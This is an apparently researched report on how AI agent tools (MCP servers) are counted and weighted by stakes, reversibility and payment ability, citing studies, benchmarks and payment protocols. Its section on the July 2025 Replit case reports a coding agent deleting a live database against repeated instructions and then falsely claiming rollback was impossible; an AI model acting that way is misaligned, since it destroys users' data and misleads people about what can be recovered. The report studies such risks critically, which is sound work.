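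O'Reilly's result is compatible with Stein's finding that 36% of tools can act. The customer-records server, with its nine read tools and one write tool, would count as a server that does both, but in a count of tools it would add nine to perception and one to action. O'Reilly's result is therefore more comparable to Stein's figure of 58% of servers.

Stars are a weaker measure of use than downloads because they accumulate over a project's life and belong to a whole repository, which may contain much more than an MCP server. Even so, the star counts match the download data on some important points. The top ten servers held 45.7% of the stars, and browser control was near the top here too, with 61,000 stars for a server called Browser Use and 18,425 for Playwright. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the most popular servers can write. However, the O'Reilly analysis is a snapshot,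 so it can't confirm that the share was growing.

### Newer and larger collections

By late November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had announced no update to Stein's study on its blog, so the 65% figure is about ten months old. The official registry alone grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers in the 39 days between Afsar's two counts, so the mix of tools could have changed a lot since February.

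Researchers have since built larger collections, but without a comparable split between tools that read and tools that act. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from servers' source code, 7.5 times as many as Stein found. The 368,754 usable listings they found across 17 marketplaces referred to only 124,267 distinct servers, so counting listings would overstate the number of servers about threefold.

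Tang and colleagues sort tools into 58,915 narrow capabilities, such as sending an email through Gmail, for which they found 18 tools. In principle, someone could update Stein's 36% by labeling each capability as reading or acting, but the sorting is weakest at telling operations apart, which this labeling would require. It relies partly on numerical representations of text, which separate topics better than operations, so `create_issue` and `delete_issue` look much alike. In a sample check, 87% of tools were in the right group. The errors included tools grouped with others that used the same resource but performed a different operation, so a tool that reads customer records could end up among tools that edit them.

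For *MCP-Eco* (2026), Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues searched public software projects for the configuration files in which developers list the MCP servers a project should use. They found 9,200 entries and could match 5,975 of them to known servers. Counting these listings instead of downloads avoids one of the main problems with downloads, because a project that lists a server counts once, however many times its machines reinstall it. As Tounoussi and colleagues point out, the entries show only what developers have set up, and private projects are missing. But if someone classified the tools on those servers, the data could give the share of projects that connect at least one action tool, which is closer to a measure of reach than any share of downloads.

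Even a perfect update would leave the action category very broad. Stein's instructions put `execute_trade` in the same subcategory as tools for calendars and social media, so a stock purchase and a lunch appointment each count as one action. Stein recommends that future studies divide the category further, for instance by how long an action's effects last, how serious they are and whether anyone can reverse them.

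## Does a server's field of work show how much is at stake?

A server's field of work is useful for finding tools that deserve a closer look, but it is a poor basis for weighting them. A mistaken stock trade usually does more harm than a mistaken calendar entry, and sorting by field is one way to tell such actions apart. It assumes that tools for finance or medicine carry higher stakes than tools for making music. Researchers have sorted servers by field in at least three ways, and Stein has also matched tools to occupations, each scored for how much its decisions matter.

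### Three sets of categories

Stein's categories come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work. It lists 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations, too many for a language model to process at once, so Stein arranged them in three levels. A program grouped tasks with similar wording into 400 clusters, then put each cluster under the closest of 12 broad fields. The fields match those in an earlier Anthropic study of how people use Claude.

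One of Stein's examples is `get_investment_holdings`, a tool that shows a user's investments. Stein doesn't report where it ended up, but the published part of the hierarchy suggests a likely path:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the tool's listing and picks one of the 12 fields. Here it would pick business management, finance and customer service.
2. It picks one of the clusters in that field, of which there are about 33 on average. The best match is "Financial analysis and investment portfolio management".
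3. It picks one of the tasks in that cluster, of which there are about 47 on average. A plausible choice is "Evaluate investment performance and risk".

The model compares about 92 options in all instead of 18,796. Each O\*NET task belongs to an occupation, so the tool is also assigned one, such as financial analyst. However, a wrong choice at the first step rules out the right task at the third. The model is also told to choose the single best match, without "none" as an option, so a tool that could serve any occupation still gets one. All but two of the 177,436 tools received a field.

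O'Reilly's 15 categories mix fields of work with technical functions. "Finance" is a field, while "Auth" (login systems) and "Computer and Web Automation" are functions that any field might use. sruly's *MCP-In-Practice*, the published dataset behind O'Reilly's analysis, defines each category and what it excludes. Finance, for example, excludes payment processing, which belongs to "Commerce & Payment". Health care, law and education have no category of their own. O'Reilly acknowledges that many servers would fit several categories.

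Li and colleagues used the 23 categories of the MCP Market directory. Three of them, "Featured", "Official" and "Other", aren't fields of work, and "Other" has 497 entries. None of the 23 covers finance, medicine or law, so a regulator could not use them to find trading or prescription tools.

### Why the software share ranges from 25% to 90%

The three schemes give very different impressions of how much agents' work consists of software and IT:

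| What is counted | Categories included | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools (Stein) | IT systems | 67% |
| Published servers (Stein) | IT systems | 68% |
| Server downloads (Stein) | IT systems | 90% |
| Server uses on Smithery (Stein) | IT systems | 65% |
| Servers on MCP Market (Li and colleagues) | Developer tools and API development | 43% |
| GitHub stars (O'Reilly) | Software engineering | 25% |
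| GitHub stars (O'Reilly) | Software engineering, web automation, and database and search | 73% |

Most of the gap between 25% and 90% comes from how the categories are defined. O'Reilly's "Software Engineering" covers writing, testing, securing and running software, while browser automation (24.8% of stars) and databases and search engines (23.1%) have their own categories. Stein's IT field is much wider. When Stein used an algorithm to group servers without preset fields, clusters of search and security tools fell under IT.

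Adding the two neighbouring categories to O'Reilly's figure raises it from 25% to 73%, which closes 48 points of the 65-point gap. This is approximate because Stein's scheme would put some of those servers elsewhere, such as one called deep-research, which it classes as science. Some of O'Reilly's smaller categories, such as tools for managing language models, probably belong in IT too.

The same adjustment works for Li and colleagues' data. Developer tools and API development make up 43% of the entries, and adding nine other technical categories, such as databases, cloud infrastructure and web scraping, brings the total to 66%. The category counts exceed the number of servers by 55, so a few servers presumably appear twice.

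Different measures of popularity probably account for much of the remaining 17 points, although the two collections also differ in date and source. Within Stein's data, where the categories stay the same, IT makes up 68% of servers, 90% of downloads and 65% of uses on Smithery. Stein's text puts the Smithery figure at 80%, but the detailed breakdown gives 65% when each use of a server counts once and 75% when servers with more tools count for more. Once the categories roughly match, IT's share is about two-thirds to three-quarters by stars, Smithery uses or plain counts of servers, and is higher only by downloads, which lean towards developers.

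The shares of smaller fields depend even more on how an analyst draws the boundaries. Stein sorted the servers both by task and by occupation. On Smithery, servers for scientific research receive 23% of use in the sorting by task, but servers for life, physical and social scientists receive only 5% in the sorting by occupation. Servers for architects and engineers receive 16%, although the matching task field, infrastructure and engineering design, receives almost none. The two sortings probably put a few popular servers in different fields.

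### A score for stakes

To estimate how much depends on an agent's actions, Stein used an O\*NET survey question in which workers rate the results their decisions usually have on other people, or on their employer's image, reputation or finances. In O\*NET's *Software Developers* profile, 49% of respondents answered "moderate results", 31% "minor results" and 13% "no results".

O\*NET averages the answers for each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5, which converts to a scale from 0 to 100:

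stakes score = (rating − 1) / 4 × 100

Stein calls occupations that score below 50 low-stakes, those from 50 to 75 medium-stakes and those above 75 high-stakes. An occupation therefore needs an average rating above 4 to count as high-stakes.

Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicts. Outside finance, Stein found relatively few high-stakes integrations from official publishers. High-stakes servers include ones for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents.

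The ratings themselves give reason for caution. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, a page that republishes O\*NET data, lists the highest and lowest of 894 occupations. Converting some of its ratings gives these scores:

| Occupation | Rating (1 to 5) | Stakes score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | 4.99 | 100 | High |
| Bicycle repairers | 4.79 | 95 | High |
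| Chief executives | 4.75 | 94 | High |
| Average of all occupations | 3.78 | 70 | Medium |
| Software developers | 2.55 | 39 | Low |
| Psychiatric technicians | 2.38 | 35 | Low |

The average occupation scores near the top of the medium band, so the typical score would be medium even if developers picked occupations to build tools for at random.

Bicycle repairers rank just above chief executives. The repairers' answers are reasonable, since a badly fitted brake can injure a rider and damage a small shop's reputation. In O\*NET's *Bicycle Repairers* profile, 98% of respondents said they made decisions every day that affected other people or their employer. But the question doesn't measure how many people a decision affects, and a chief executive's decision to close a factory can affect many more people than a repairer's decisions do.

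The survey also asks about usual results, while someone assessing an agent needs to know about mistakes too. O\*NET has a more relevant question, "Consequence of Error", about how serious the result would usually be if a worker made a mistake that wasn't easy to correct. Among software developers, 30% answered "fairly serious" and 13% "not serious at all". A score based on this question would still describe people's jobs rather than tools, but it would be more suitable for weighting integrations.

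Stein leaves numbers off the axis of the stakes chart because, according to the caption, the absolute values are "meaningless and imprecise". That is hard to reconcile with fixed cut-offs at 50 and 75, which depend on absolute values. According to O\*NET's documentation, its *Work Context* data include a standard error and confidence limits for each rating, so an analyst could at least identify occupations whose band is uncertain.

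### How far the inference holds

A server's field of work shows how much is at stake only if the model assigns each tool to the right occupation and that occupation's score describes what the tool does.

Stein's 14 human checkers also assigned servers and tools to the 12 fields, and they agreed with the model on 78% of servers and 74% of tools. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because IT is so common that someone who answered "IT" every time would agree with the model on about 68% of servers and 67% of tools.

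Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between labellers after correcting for chance, was only 0.32 for servers and 0.57 for tools. Labels drawn at random from Stein's mix of fields would match nearly half the time, so a kappa of 0.32 means two people would agree on roughly 65% of servers. Tools may be easier to classify because each does one thing, while a server can bundle several. But six people labelled the servers and eight labelled the tools, so some of the difference in kappa may come from the labellers.

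These checks cover only the broadest level. Stein warns that the lower levels are less reliable, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed there less than 70% of the time. Stein therefore concentrates on the 12 fields and on broad groups of occupations. But the stakes scores are for individual occupations, which the model reaches through those lower levels.

A small error in matching a tool to an occupation can change the tool's band. Both software developers and systems administrators edit files, so the model could reasonably match a file-editing tool to either. On the ratings above, developers are in the low band, while Stein places systems administration in the medium band. Matching the tool to administrators instead of developers would therefore move it up a band without any change in what it can do.

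Even a correctly identified occupation may be a poor guide to how much is at stake when a tool is used. Stein observes that tools for high-stakes occupations usually support their less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. A doctor's score of nearly 100 reflects diagnoses and treatment decisions, so a program that adjusts the contrast of a scan shouldn't inherit it. Likewise, a tool that adds a share to a watchlist and one that buys it could both receive a financial analyst's score.

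These ratings can also understate the stakes. Stein's examples of low-stakes actions include grading students in bulk, although grades can determine who graduates. Software developers score only 39, yet Stein cites an accident in which a coding tool wiped a software company's live database. The person who usually does a job may work under supervision, keep backups and notice mistakes early, while an agent with the same access may have none of these safeguards.

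Stein also fitted a curve relating each occupation's stakes score to its number of action tools. The curve explains about 3% of the variation in tool numbers between occupations (R² ≈ 0.03). The relationship is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but so weak that an occupation's score barely helps to predict how many action tools exist for it.

The curve predicts the number of tools and contains no data on harm, so this result doesn't directly test whether high-scoring occupations have more dangerous tools. But it does weaken the description of finance as an outlier, because many occupations must lie far from a curve that fits so badly. The fact that finance has many action tools is more informative than its distance from the curve.

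Fields are also a loose guide to technical privilege. Li and colleagues conclude that developer tools and API development are the riskiest categories because they have the highest totals. But those totals appear to count servers, so they mainly reflect the size of the categories. The share of servers that make system calls, such as starting other programs, gives a different order:

| Category on MCP Market | Servers | Share making system calls |
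|---|---|---|
| Security and testing | 77 | 81% |
| Productivity and workflow | 147 | 69% |
| Developer tools | 626 | 54% |
| API development | 511 | 38% |

API development is below the 48% average for all servers, while the harmless-sounding "productivity" is well above it. Someone who gave extra weight to the two largest categories would miss this.

### Where fields still help

A defender of classification by field can reply that it helps regulators decide where to look, even if it doesn't measure danger, because their powers usually follow sectors. A financial authority that can't examine 177,000 tools can start with the ones for trading and payments. Stein developed the monitoring with this use in mind, in a trial with UK financial authorities.

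The reply is convincing for this purpose, partly because public tools appear early. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Stein expects interviews and surveys of regulated companies to detect new uses months or a year later, but to give much better information about who uses a tool and for what. Scanning by field can therefore help an authority decide which companies to question.

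High-stakes fields can also be small enough for people to review by hand. Stein found 186 health care servers with 1,642 tools, and only 19 servers for energy and power systems. A few specialists could read every description and separate image-processing tools from prescribing tools. They would also catch some of the model's errors, but they would miss medical tools that the model had wrongly placed in other fields and private tools that hospitals and companies never publish.

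A server's field of work also helps an analyst judge the stakes when the tool's operation is already known. A tool called `update_record` might correct recipes on one server and patients' allergy lists on another. The code for the two tools could be nearly identical, but a mistake in an allergy list could kill someone.

A server's field of work is a better guide to the stakes when its tools are narrow. A browser can operate a hospital's, a bank's or a shop's website, but Stein's scheme gives each browser tool only one field. General-purpose servers received about 45% of downloads, and all fields outside IT together received only about 10%, so at least three-quarters of the general-purpose downloads must count as IT, whatever people used the servers for. Software's apparent dominance may therefore partly reflect agents doing other work, such as filling in tax forms or ordering groceries.

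Stein expects tool monitoring to reveal less about particular sectors as general-purpose tools spread. One suggestion is to monitor "skills", which are published instructions that guide an agent through a specific workflow. A browser tool has the same description in every field, but a skill for submitting insurance claims through that browser would show which field the agent is working in.

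## Which actions can be undone?

Stein recommends that future studies examine whether actions can be reversed, a question that applies across fields of work. In any business, someone can delete a mistaken calendar entry in seconds but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file to a stranger.

### Five grades

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five grades, shown here with everyday examples:

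| Grade | What it takes to put the action right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Looking up a train time |
| Restorable | Returning to exactly the earlier state | Restoring the previous version of a private file |
| Compensable | A further action that gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Refunding a payment |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Regaining access to a locked account |
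| Irreversible | Nothing can put it right | Sending private data to a stranger |

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action already has the power to write that state back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version. A log of every edit to a public web page meets the first condition, but the third fails if readers have already relied on a wrong price.

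Compensating for an action does not reverse all of its effects. A refund returns the money, but a household near its overdraft limit may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. A correction to a mistaken email leaves the original in the inbox, and the recipient may already have acted on it. A refund button therefore does not make a payment compensable unless the knock-on harm is also limited.

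Researchers have differed on which actions count as reversible. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for undoing agents' actions, gives deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undo. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues for describing undo by its consequences, since reverting a file on one's own computer doesn't retract a published release. Consequences are the better standard for measuring harm, because the harm from a message comes from people reading it.

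Waghmare and Sufi gave draft grades to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 (15%) restorable. These labels are shaky, because many changed when Sufi later reviewed a sample that included all 31 restorable tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. The new ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and were more severe for 67. Only two tools in the sample were rated restorable after this review. Some of the disagreements were about who could undo the change and whether outsiders might have seen it, which is rarely clear from a tool's description.

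### Additive, repeatable and reversible

An action can be additive, meaning that it deletes and overwrites nothing, and still be irreversible. It can also be idempotent, or safe to repeat, without being reversible. The three properties come apart in ordinary cases:

| Action | Deletes or overwrites something? | Safe to repeat? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | No | No | No |
| Making a private document public | No | Yes | Not once someone has read it |
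| Adding an event to one's own calendar | No | No | Yes |
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sending an email isn't destructive by MCP's definition, yet the sender can't take it back. Deleting a file is destructive, even if the owner can restore it from a backup.

The vocabulary varies between papers. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing at all, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Its definition of a reversible action is the standard one. An action *a* is reversible if some other action *a*⁻¹ cancels it, so that doing one and then the other is the same as doing nothing:

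*a*⁻¹ ∘ *a* = identity

None of MCP's four hints indicates whether such an action exists, who may perform it, what it costs or how long it remains available. Waghmare and Sufi tried to infer grades from the hints, and the inferred grades matched their draft labels for 363 of the 481 tools they could compare. Their rules cannot produce the grade "compensable" from any combination of hints, so all 13 tools with that label received a different grade.

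### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make any changes, but it deleted the app's live database. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, says the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback would not work. This was false. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups.

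A way to recover the data had been public for two months. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described a Replit feature that saved an app's code and database together and typically kept the data's history for up to seven days. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide also listed database changes as reversible by rollback. SaaStr says the agent made its mistake because it lacked access to Replit's backup documentation. That is plausible, but language models also make false statements about documents they can read.

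Neither SaaStr nor Fortune says how long the recovery took or how many records came back. But the case shows that deleting a live database can sometimes be reversed, although Stein attributes such accidents to tools for irreversible actions. Delay can also make a reversible action irreversible. If Lemkin had believed the agent until the saved history expired, the loss could have become permanent without any change to the tool.

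### What recovery depends on

Replit has since separated the database for development from the one that holds live data, and Replit's agent can no longer modify the live one. A person still can, and Replit's recovery rules show how much the grade of a deletion depends on settings and permissions:

- Replit keeps a continuous history of the live database for seven days by default. The owner can shorten this to six hours or turn it off, and some plans allow 28 days.
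- Only people with permission to edit the database can restore it.
- Restoring from this history replaces the live data, and the owner can't move forward again afterwards. Any orders that customers placed after the mistake disappear.
- Restoring a daily backup preserves the replaced data, but the owner needs Replit's support staff to get it back.

A deleted customer table could therefore be recoverable in one app but not in another, where the owner had turned off the history and kept no backups. The rollback rules can also be hard to follow. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says a rollback leaves the development database alone unless users select it, while the company's data recovery page says the database is restored along with the code. Both pages say a rollback doesn't restore the live database.

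An action is also harder to undo once other people have made later changes. Suppose an agent makes a mistaken change and a colleague then makes a useful one. The owner wants to keep only the useful change, but restoring a copy from before the mistake removes both.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. When the colleague had edited a different paragraph, restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work in all four trials. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, mistaken and current versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

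In Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, a common way to undo a change is to step back one saved version. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent's mistake, stepping back removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and left the mistake in place.

Even for closing a browser tab, how much could be undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor returned in none of the three. These tests used a few artificial files and web pages, so they show that recovery can fail in these ways but not how often it does.

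### Engineering that changes the grade

In GoEX, Patil and colleagues wanted people to check an agent's results afterward instead of approving each step, which is safe only if they can undo a bad result. GoEX offered two ways to undo one, called "reversal" and "versioning". In reversal, a language model writes an undo command for each action, and GoEX can test both the action and the undo command on a small mock database or a copy of the files. In versioning, GoEX leaves a database change uncommitted until the user accepts it, or saves file versions in Git. Versioning guarantees that the change can be undone but slows the system down. Reversal lets other users keep working but depends on the model writing the right undo command.

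When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues presented a design but did not measure how often the generated undo commands worked.

Several other techniques can make an action easier to reverse or stop a mistake before it takes effect:

**Soft deletion** hides a record and erases it only after a set period, during which the owner can restore it. If a service offers no such period, the software around the agent can keep its own copy of the record. Patil and colleagues suggest doing this before an agent deletes an email.

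A **dry run** shows what a command would do without running it. Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, offer dry runs. A dry run helps someone catch a mistake before running the command, but it can't undo the command afterward.

*Cordon* (2026) proposes staging an agent's changes by holding back all outside effects until a check of the whole task succeeds. An email waiting in a queue, for example, can still be discarded. But if the agent needs a reply before it can continue, it must send the email before the check.

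**Compensating steps.** The "saga" pattern, from 1987 database research, divides a long task into steps and pairs each with another step that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book the car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to agents, using saved inputs and outputs to work out what to reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating step, so the repair can be wrong too. GoEX's reversal method has the same weakness.

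*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents act at once, reversing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others, a problem that better models won't remove.

### How well do agents recover?

A service's undo function is useful only if someone notices the mistake and uses it correctly. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in simulated tasks, then had other models continue from the moment after each error. Before testing any model, they checked whether each error could be fixed. They demonstrated a fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 had one.

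Dokme and colleagues counted a run as a full recovery only if the model corrected the error, finished the task and, where there was a user, told them about the error. The best of 12 models did this in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with repair instructions. Even a perfect agent would score below 100%, because the totals include errors that no agent could fix. But the models' ability was also a limit, since 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix were never corrected by any model.

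Finishing the task was also a poor sign that the error had been fixed. In one of the three test environments, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. For the errors where Dokme and colleagues could pinpoint when a fix became impossible, that point was the mistaken action itself, so even an immediate response would have been too late.

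In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower problem, in which a server carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with this fault. Agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs (84%) and 1,124 of the 2,406 matching faulty runs (47%). Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53% of trials.

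An idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request, raised success from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. The key prevents a duplicate payment that someone would then have to reverse, but it doesn't make the original payment reversible. Only three of the 12 services tested supported such keys, and duplicates still occurred in 45% of trials across all 12. The main study used two small models, although Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between normal performance and recovery in commercial models.

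There is less evidence that grading actions by reversibility works better than simply separating reads from writes. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 agent runs and counted how often different rules would have paused for approval. Asking before every write would have caused 1,895 pauses in the harmless runs and caught the harmful action in 18 of 29 attacks. Asking according to their grades would have caused 1,891 pauses and also caught 18. A stricter version caught all 29 with 1,904 pauses, but it did so by treating web lookups as a possible way to leak data. The grades may have made little difference because so few writes qualify as restorable.

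### Recording reversibility in a measure

For each kind of action, a measure of reach could record how much of the loss someone can recover, how long recovery takes and how much it costs.

The recoverable share depends on what the owner has saved and how soon someone notices the loss. Suppose a shop's database holds 10,000 orders and gains 240 a day at a steady rate, and an agent deletes everything at 6 p.m. The previous midnight's backup lacks the last 180 orders, so it can restore 98.2% of them. A continuous history could restore almost all of them. If the shop keeps backups for seven days and has a 90% chance of noticing within that time, the expected share is:

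0.90 × 98.2% ≈ 88%

In the SecondChance data, between 44% and 88% of the errors had a fix, depending on how many of the unsettled cases were fixable. These percentages come from a selected set of errors, so they don't show how often agents' mistakes in general can be fixed.

Time to restore should be measured until work can resume. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured a simple method of restoring an agent's workspace that took 14.2 seconds. Copying the files took only 4% of that time, and the rest was spent restarting the agent, reloading its data and repeating its earlier actions. The cost of restoring should include storage as well as repairs, since Replit charges for keeping database history.

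An owner can measure all three by damaging a copy of the system and restoring it. Published research offers few results to use instead. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back, and that methods for reversing effects on outside systems were rarer still.

Public server listings can't include these figures, because the developer who publishes a tool doesn't know how each user will set it up. The `execute_sql` tool has the same listing whether the database behind it has 28 days of history or none. Backup settings and restoration rights are also usually private.

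A census of public tools can still partly record which actions can be undone. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an ungraded tool counts as irreversible unless trusted hints support a milder grade. An owner with a confirmed backup can then lower the grade for that system, but never for a disclosure. An analyst with only the listing can therefore identify many irreversible actions, since no backup can recall information sent to outsiders, but can't confirm that a deletion is reversible.

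## Which integrations can move money, and how freely?

Payments vary in how easily they can be reversed. A shop can refund a card purchase, which makes it compensable, but nobody can recall a cryptocurrency transfer once it has settled. Payments are easier to weight than most actions because their size is already a number. Finance stood out in Stein's data for its many action tools in high-stakes occupations, and Stein gave payments their own scale.

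### Five levels

Stein used a language model to give each MCP server a level from 0 to 4, based on its published description:

| Level | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing involving payments | Looking up the weather |
| 1 | Show information about payments | `asher-mcp`, which shows bank balances and past transactions |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link, but not pay it | Sending a customer an invoice with a "pay now" link |
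| 3 | Pay through another company's service | Charging a saved card through Stripe |
| 4 | Pay directly | `base-mcp`, which sends cryptocurrency from a wallet |

The level 4 example works on Base, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions) that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase helped create. To set up the server, the user supplies the wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises transfers. The server can then sign transfers without approval from a bank or payment company.

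At level 3 there is such a company, which may refuse a suspicious payment, freeze the account or arrange a refund. At level 2 someone else still has to pay, but a customer who is sent a link with the wrong amount may well pay it.

Despite its name, Stein's scale of "payment autonomy" doesn't measure how far an agent proceeds without human involvement. A level 3 server might charge a card with no confirmation, while the application connected to a level 4 server might ask the user before every transfer.

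Level 0 is the least reliable level. Stein's examples include Desktop Commander, a server that can run any command on a computer, which scores 0 because it is "not payment focused". If the user has saved a card in a browser, an agent with that server might be able to buy things with it. General-purpose servers are popular, so much of agents' practical ability to pay may come from servers scored 0. Another example has almost no documentation and also scores 0, on the assumption that it doesn't handle payments. Both choices make the count of servers that can move money too low.

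### From 47 servers to 1,578

Stein counted 47 servers with "payment execution capabilities" in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. That description fits levels 3 and 4, but the caption of Stein's chart describes them as having "any tools for payments", which could include levels 1 and 2. Stein's blog post gives similar figures for a slightly shorter period, with the count rising from 46 to over 1,200 by January 2026.

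The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, but the total number of published tools grew 36-fold over the same period, from about 4,888 to 177,436. If servers had about nine tools each at the start, as they did at the end, payment servers made up roughly 9% of all servers in January 2025 and 8% in February 2026. These figures therefore don't suggest that developers turned towards payments in particular. Stein does find a shift within payments towards cryptocurrency tools that pay directly.

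Six people checked the model's payment levels and agreed with it 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. This is weak support for the scale, because most servers have nothing to do with payments. If the 1,578 includes every server above level 0, then 92% of servers score 0, and someone who answered "0" for every server in a random sample would agree with the model more often than the six checkers did. A random sample of 100 servers would include only about eight that handle payments, too few to show whether the model can tell level 3 from level 4. A sample of only payment servers would be a much better test.

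The monitoring is part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. One concern is that agents could make riskier payments, such as cryptocurrency transfers, on a larger scale, with less oversight and fewer ways to reverse them. Another is that many agents could withdraw money at once and leave a bank short of cash. Public servers were an early indicator here too. A Coinbase wallet server appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official one.

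A count of servers doesn't measure how much money has moved. One server may have no users, while another handles a company's whole payroll. To assess risks to the financial system, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated their activity is in particular markets or periods, and whether they tend to act the same way at the same time, all of which require payment records.

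### What the scale leaves out

The five levels describe the route a payment takes. They leave out how much the agent can spend, whom it can pay, when its permission expires and whether the payer can dispute the payment afterwards. Card customers can ask for a chargeback, in which the card company takes the money back from the seller, while most blockchain transfers are final.

These omissions can reverse the ranking. Suppose agent B has a level 4 wallet holding £20 of cryptocurrency, and another agent has a level 3 account with a monthly limit of £5,000. The most that each owner could lose in a month is:

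maximum loss = amount the agent can pay out × (1 − share recovered)

B's owner could lose the whole £20, since none of it is recoverable. If chargebacks recover 90% of mistaken payments from the account, its owner could still lose £500, or 25 times as much. The account would be safer only if its owner could recover more than 99.6% of the money.

Automatic top-ups can increase the loss. If B's owner has set the wallet to top up by £20 whenever it is empty, and B empties it every day, the loss over 30 days could reach £600. The amount at risk is therefore everything the agent can spend before someone notices and stops it, which may be much more than the balance at any one time.

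A list of approved payees would make the £5,000 account safer, because a hijacked agent could then pay only known suppliers, who would probably return any overpayment.

### How payment schemes limit an agent

Several companies have designed ways for users to set such limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most detailed. According to its documentation, current payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy", so a merchant cannot verify what a user has authorised an agent to do.

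AP2's answer is a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In the first, the user sees the final order and approves it. In the second, the user isn't present for the purchase and approves limits in advance:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate containing the limits.
2. The user approves it on a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved.
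3. The agent finds something to buy and signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, using its own key.
4. The company that supplies the card or account details checks the closed mandate against the limits. It releases a payment credential only if the purchase complies.
5. The merchant checks the order against a separate mandate that covers what the agent may buy.

In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an agent may spend up to $200 at one named shop within an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed mandate for $199. Other available limits cover the total budget, the number and frequency of repeat payments, payment dates, and which card or account the agent may use.

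This covers most of what Stein's scale omits, but the user decides how strict the limits are, and the documentation doesn't require any of them. For example, it recommends setting the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but the expiry field is optional.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, and the $200 example uses 20000, but another example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote the limit in cents and another's read it in dollars, a $200 cap would become $20,000.

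AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so the checks must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. But one safeguard depends on the agent, which must not reuse an open mandate unless its previous attempt was rejected. A faulty agent might break this rule and make two $199 purchases, each within the $200 limit. The company checking the payments could catch this by keeping a record of earlier ones, which AP2 explicitly requires for the budget limit.

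OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol has fewer settings, but all of them are mandatory. The protocol's *Delegate payment* exchanges a shopper's card details for a token that stands in for the card. Each token must have a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time, and currently permits only one payment. The protocol keeps the raw card details hidden, and the business remains the legal seller and handles the order.

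A thief who steals a token with a $100 maximum can therefore spend at most $100, and only at one shop. The protocol's token has no field for a spending limit across purchases, so an agent that could obtain 20 such tokens without the user's approval could spend $2,000. An AP2 budget can prevent this by capping the total.

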